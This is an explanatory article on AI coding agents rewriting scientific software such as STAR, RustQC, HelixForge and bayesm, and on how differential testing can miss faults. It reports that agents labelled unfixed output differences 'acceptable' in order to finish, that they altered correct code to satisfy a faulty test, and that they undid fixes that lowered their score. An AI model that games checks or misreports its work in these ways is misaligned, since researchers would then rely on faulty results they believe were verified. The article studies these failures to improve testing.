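The automatic tests checked inputs that the researchers had chosen, and the study included no numeric variants or shifted inputs, so a pass was little evidence that the code would work on other inputs. The researchers had also tested and revised the wording of the problems using code-davinci-002, and they warn that a newly written problem would probably not get the same accuracy. That model always failed when asked for the stiffness of the bond between two atoms of different masses, an unusual variant of a common question. White and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar form may have been the reason.

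### Algorithms written from published papers

In *From Articles to Code*, Movassaghi, Momenzadeh and Meyer (2025) asked models to write five whole algorithms from the papers that describe them, then compared the results with the published software. Only OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, produced working versions of all five.

| Algorithm | What it does | Data for the comparison | Result for o4-mini |
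|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Classifies items by combining many decision trees | Iris flower measurements, split at random 100 times | About as accurate as the standard library |
| ComBat | Removes differences between batches of laboratory measurements | Artificial data with two batches, generated 100 times | Equivalent on three measures of how well the batches mixed |
| Augusta | Infers which genes increase or decrease the activity of others | Gene activity over time in a bacterium | Same connections, but many with the wrong sign |
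| SERRF | Removes errors that build up over many chemical measurements | Example file from the published software | Worked on the second prompt, judging by plots |
| GSEA | Finds groups of related genes that stand out in an experiment | Proteins from 89 human cells | Same top 15 groups, in a slightly different order |

Other models failed more often. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash could not produce a working version of ComBat. Gemini's first SERRF program, based on the paper alone, didn't run. When given a link to the original code, it wrote a program that ran but removed hardly any of the error.

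The Augusta program found exactly the same connections as the published package. But the precision and recall that Movassaghi and colleagues report imply that the signs agreed for only about 48% of the connections, which is no better than chance. Repeated attempts gave essentially the same result. Given the package's source code, the model wrote a version that matched exactly.

One reason for the mismatch was that the paper says to sort measurements into bins but doesn't say how. Two programs could therefore follow the paper but sort the same data differently, and only one would match the package. To put 1, 2, 3 and 100 into two bins, one program could make the bins equally wide, which separates 100 from the rest, while the other could put two numbers in each bin, which separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 100.

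The researchers also used weaker measures of agreement for some algorithms. For the random forest, they compared accuracy instead of individual predictions. Two programs that each classify 95% of flowers correctly could disagree on as many as 10% of them. Performance could therefore be "indistinguishable from conventional libraries", as the paper claims, even if the programs often gave different answers.

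None of the prompts contained the reference software's outputs, so the models couldn't store the expected answers, as the table that replaced a compiler did. But the comparison data weren't fully independent. For Augusta and SERRF, the model developed its program on the same file the researchers used for the comparison. For ComBat, o4-mini wrote the program that generated the artificial data, so the same assumptions about batches could have affected both the algorithm and the test.

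The original code may also have been in the models' training data, since all five packages are public. The researchers told the models to "forget everything you know" about each method, but an instruction can't remove what training put into the weights. The supplied GSEA paper contains almost nothing about how the method works, so o4-mini searched the web and found the original 2005 description. As with the altered versions of familiar algorithms, changing one rule in the paper would show whether the model follows the text.

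### A replacement for STAR

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published on 28 July 2026, describes much larger rewrites. In eight accounts, the people who ran each project describe using coding agents to rewrite, repair or speed up research software. Li and colleagues, two of whom coordinated the report from OpenAI, checked the accounts for consistency but did not reproduce every result. They caution that the projects are a selected sample, so the report can't show how often such rewrites succeed.

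One project replaced STAR, a program for analysing RNA, the molecules that carry copies of a cell's active genes. A sequencing machine produces millions of *reads*, which are short stretches of genetic text, and STAR finds where in the genome each one came from. This is difficult partly because cells splice their RNA, cutting out sections and joining the remaining parts, so the two halves of one read can come from places thousands of letters apart.

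STAR has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++ code, and nobody seems to actively maintain it now. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute in Australia and colleagues directed Anthropic's agent Claude Code to write a replacement in the language Rust, named rustar-aligner. The agent could read STAR's code.

The developers used differential testing, running both programs on the same 10,000 yeast reads with the same settings. They compared five parts of the output for each read:

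- its position in the genome
- how its letters line up with the genome, including any gaps
- how confident the program is in the position
- how many places the read fits
- whether it fits properly with its partner, for reads that come in pairs from the two ends of one fragment

The programs agreed for 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired reads. Neither mapped a read that the other could not.

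These percentages exclude ties, where a read from a repeated stretch of the genome can fit several copies equally well. STAR and rustar-aligner use different random number generators to choose between the copies, so they often pick different ones, and neither choice is wrong. *STAR compatibility*, a page by scverse, the community that now maintains rustar-aligner, reports that these differences affect about 3% of reads. Counting them as disagreements would lower the agreement to about 97%.

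### What the agreement would mean for 100 million reads

If the same rates held for 100 million reads, the two programs would disagree on about 185,000 single reads or 117,000 paired ones. They would also assign about three million more reads to different copies of a repeat because of ties.

The same percentage of disagreements can affect a study differently depending on which genes they fall in. If 100 million single reads came evenly from 20,000 genes, each gene would have 5,000 reads and about nine disagreements, which would rarely matter. But if most of the 185,000 disagreements came from two similar genes, the results for those genes could be badly wrong.

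The rates are also uncertain because they come from very few disagreements. scverse's *rustar-aligner*, the project's home page, reports that 16,284 of 16,306 paired-read alignments were identical. (This is 99.865%, slightly less than the 99.883% the page also gives.) With only 22 disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate is about 0.08% to 0.2%, or 80,000 to 200,000 disagreements per 100 million alignments.

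Even that range applies only to similar reads. The human genome is about 250 times as long as the yeast genome and contains many more repeats. Most human genes undergo splicing, but only a few per cent of yeast genes do, so yeast reads barely test how STAR aligns spliced reads, which is one of its main purposes. Different settings can also run different parts of the code, and reads from another sequencing machine can have different lengths and errors.

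The yeast reads may not have been held-out inputs either. scverse's *Contributing*, a guide for developers, describes yeast test data that the project keeps for comparing the two programs. If the developers used the same 10,000 reads to correct disagreements and to make the final comparison, the programs would probably agree less on new reads.

Trials in nf-core/rnaseq, a widely used series of programs for analysing RNA data, found faults that the five-part comparison did not cover:

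- The program put unmapped reads in the wrong categories when counting them.
- It added 33 to the quality scores in one output format, which doubled the reported average quality.
- It left out information about paired reads from another output file, which made later estimates of gene activity less accurate.

The developers found these faults by running the programs that normally use STAR's results. More yeast reads would not have exposed them, because the comparison did not cover the affected outputs.

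### Why progress stopped near 90%

The agents stopped making progress at about 90% agreement. Several faults had built up on top of one another, so correcting any one of them made other tests fail, and the agents then undid the correction.

For example, suppose one fault shifts every position one letter to the right and another shifts it one letter to the left. The faults cancel, so every position is correct. Fixing only one makes every position wrong, so an agent that keeps only the changes that raise its score will never remove them.

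The developers made two changes that restarted progress. They let the agent edit STAR itself to print intermediate results, so that it could follow one read through both programs and find the first step where they differed. They also allowed the score to fall while the agent corrected the faults one at a time.

Following individual reads also helped with faults that are hard to see in the output. In some places the agent had written "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than", which matters only when two values are equal. It had also based decisions on parts of STAR's code that run only for long reads. When it edited those parts and the output stayed the same, it had to look for the fault elsewhere.

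The final agreement measures how often the outputs match, and the trace can be used to find the cause of any mismatches. But tracing requires the original source code, so an agent that could only run STAR would have had to infer the cause from differences in the output.

### Differences that agents called acceptable

RustQC, another project in the field report, combines 15 programs that check the quality of RNA data. It reads each file once instead of many times. On a sample of 186 million reads, it took 15 minutes, compared with more than 15 hours for the originals run one after another.

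Philip Ewels of the software company Seqera directed the agents. Ewels writes that he had never written any Rust. He checked the program by comparing its outputs with those of the original programs rather than reviewing it line by line. The first version took days, but getting the outputs to match took another month.

Most of the remaining faults were small differences in numbers or formatting. The agents had detected nearly all of them, but often called them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" and tried to finish the task instead of correcting them.

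Some differences, such as those from rounding, are acceptable. But if an agent chooses the tolerance after seeing the difference, it can always choose one that lets its program pass. A small difference can also have a large effect later. If a laboratory discards samples that score below 30, it will keep a sample that scores 30.001 but discard one that scores 29.999.

Ewels therefore judged the results himself instead of leaving the decision to the agents, using tests that flagged any change in a value, column, heading or file name. Seqera promises "identical or near-identical" output, but one page of the RustQC documentation claims bit-for-bit identity. The evidence on that page is more than 820,000 values that all matched, but they come from only one of the original programs.

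The amount of data also mattered, because many unusual cases appeared only in full-size data sets. By the 3/p rule, a test needs about 30 million reads to have a 95% chance of including a fault that affects one read in ten million. A test with 10,000 reads would have a 0.1% chance. Large data sets also need to be varied, and Seqera's *AI & Provenance* lists the focus on human data in RustQC's benchmarks as a known gap.

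An agent can also tailor its code too closely to small test files as it writes. In a project to speed up hifiasm, which assembles genomes from reads, early proposals set fixed sizes for data structures to suit a small development data set. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI, who ran the project, added instructions against this and tested later versions on held-out data. The best version ran 25.1% faster on artificial held-out reads but only 14.7% faster on real human reads.

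### When the test is wrong

HelixForge inserts known mutations into real DNA reads so researchers can test whether other software finds them. Its developers at the company MinosAI used OpenAI's agent Codex to replace parts of an older program, BamSurgeon, with code that runs on graphics processors.

One of their tests checked the balance between the two strands of DNA. Reads normally come from both strands in similar numbers, so a mutation that appears almost entirely on one strand looks artificial. The test reported an imbalance, and the agents changed the code that inserts mutations, but that code was correct. The test examined only a sample of the reads and selected them in a way that created a false alarm.

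The account doesn't explain how the sampling caused this, but small samples can do so by chance. If a test keeps eight reads for each mutation, at least seven will come from the same strand about 7% of the time, even when both strands are equally likely. Among 100 sound mutations, the test would wrongly flag about seven.

Changing the code until such a test passes could make a correct program worse. To check whether the test is at fault, a tester can run it on data that should pass, such as unedited reads. If it fails in the same way there, the new code can't be the cause. The tester should also run it on data with a deliberate imbalance, since a test that never fails would also pass the unedited reads.

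### When a difference is an improvement

HelixForge was meant to differ from BamSurgeon, because exact agreement would have meant reproducing a fault. BamSurgeon maps each read to the genome again after editing it, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the confidence scores. In the developers' comparison, BamSurgeon left this pattern in about 1,971 reads per run, while HelixForge left it in fewer than one on average.

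The developers could call the difference an improvement because they knew what the result should be. If a user asks for a mutation in 30% of the reads, a tester can count how many contain it. The average error in this frequency was 7.6 percentage points for BamSurgeon and 3.4 for HelixForge. These figures come from one donor and a small part of one chromosome. HelixForge's source code is not public, but academic researchers can test the program through a website.

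Judging a disagreement between the two programs requires a standard independent of both. The file format is such a standard for the quality scores in rustar-aligner, and under it, adding 33 was an error. For tied reads, no standard favours either program's choice, so the difference is neither an error nor an improvement.

A measure of agreement with the original can also miss errors if it is too broad. In a rewrite of bayesm, a package for statistical models, the agents added a method from a related package. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with those of the original method, but for 11 of the 14 quantities in the model, the two methods' averages differed by more than the developers' tolerance. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it would be 1 even if every number in one set were twice the corresponding number in the other.

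The agents also added ways of calculating the models' estimates that the original package didn't have. One of these set the scale for each estimated quantity to 1 divided by the variance instead of the variance. It still passed tests on models whose quantities all had about the same spread, because another part of the program compensated for the error. The error appeared in a model where one quantity varied about nine times as much as the others.

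To find faults without a reference program, the developers worked from known answers:

1. They drew a true value at random from the range of values that the model considers plausible.
2. They generated artificial data from that value.
3. They ran the program, which returns many possible values, and recorded where the true value ranked among them.
4. They repeated this 500 to 1,000 times for each model.

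If the program is correct, every rank should be about equally common. For one quantity, ranks near one end were too common, which revealed a second fault that comparisons of averages had missed. After the developers corrected it, the ranks were consistent with an even spread. The check covers only data that the model could generate and the quantities whose ranks the developers examined.

Even an improvement can cause problems for someone who needs a direct replacement. A laboratory that has processed half its samples with STAR may need to process the other half with the same steps, including any faulty ones. Otherwise, a difference between the programs could be mistaken for a difference between the samples. Ewels similarly argues that results must remain usable together even when they come from different laboratories, times and rewrites.

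The rustar-aligner developers therefore aimed to match STAR closely before improving on it. While copying STAR, they can treat every unexplained difference as a possible fault. When they later change the method on purpose, they can publish the change as a new version and check that only the intended results differ.
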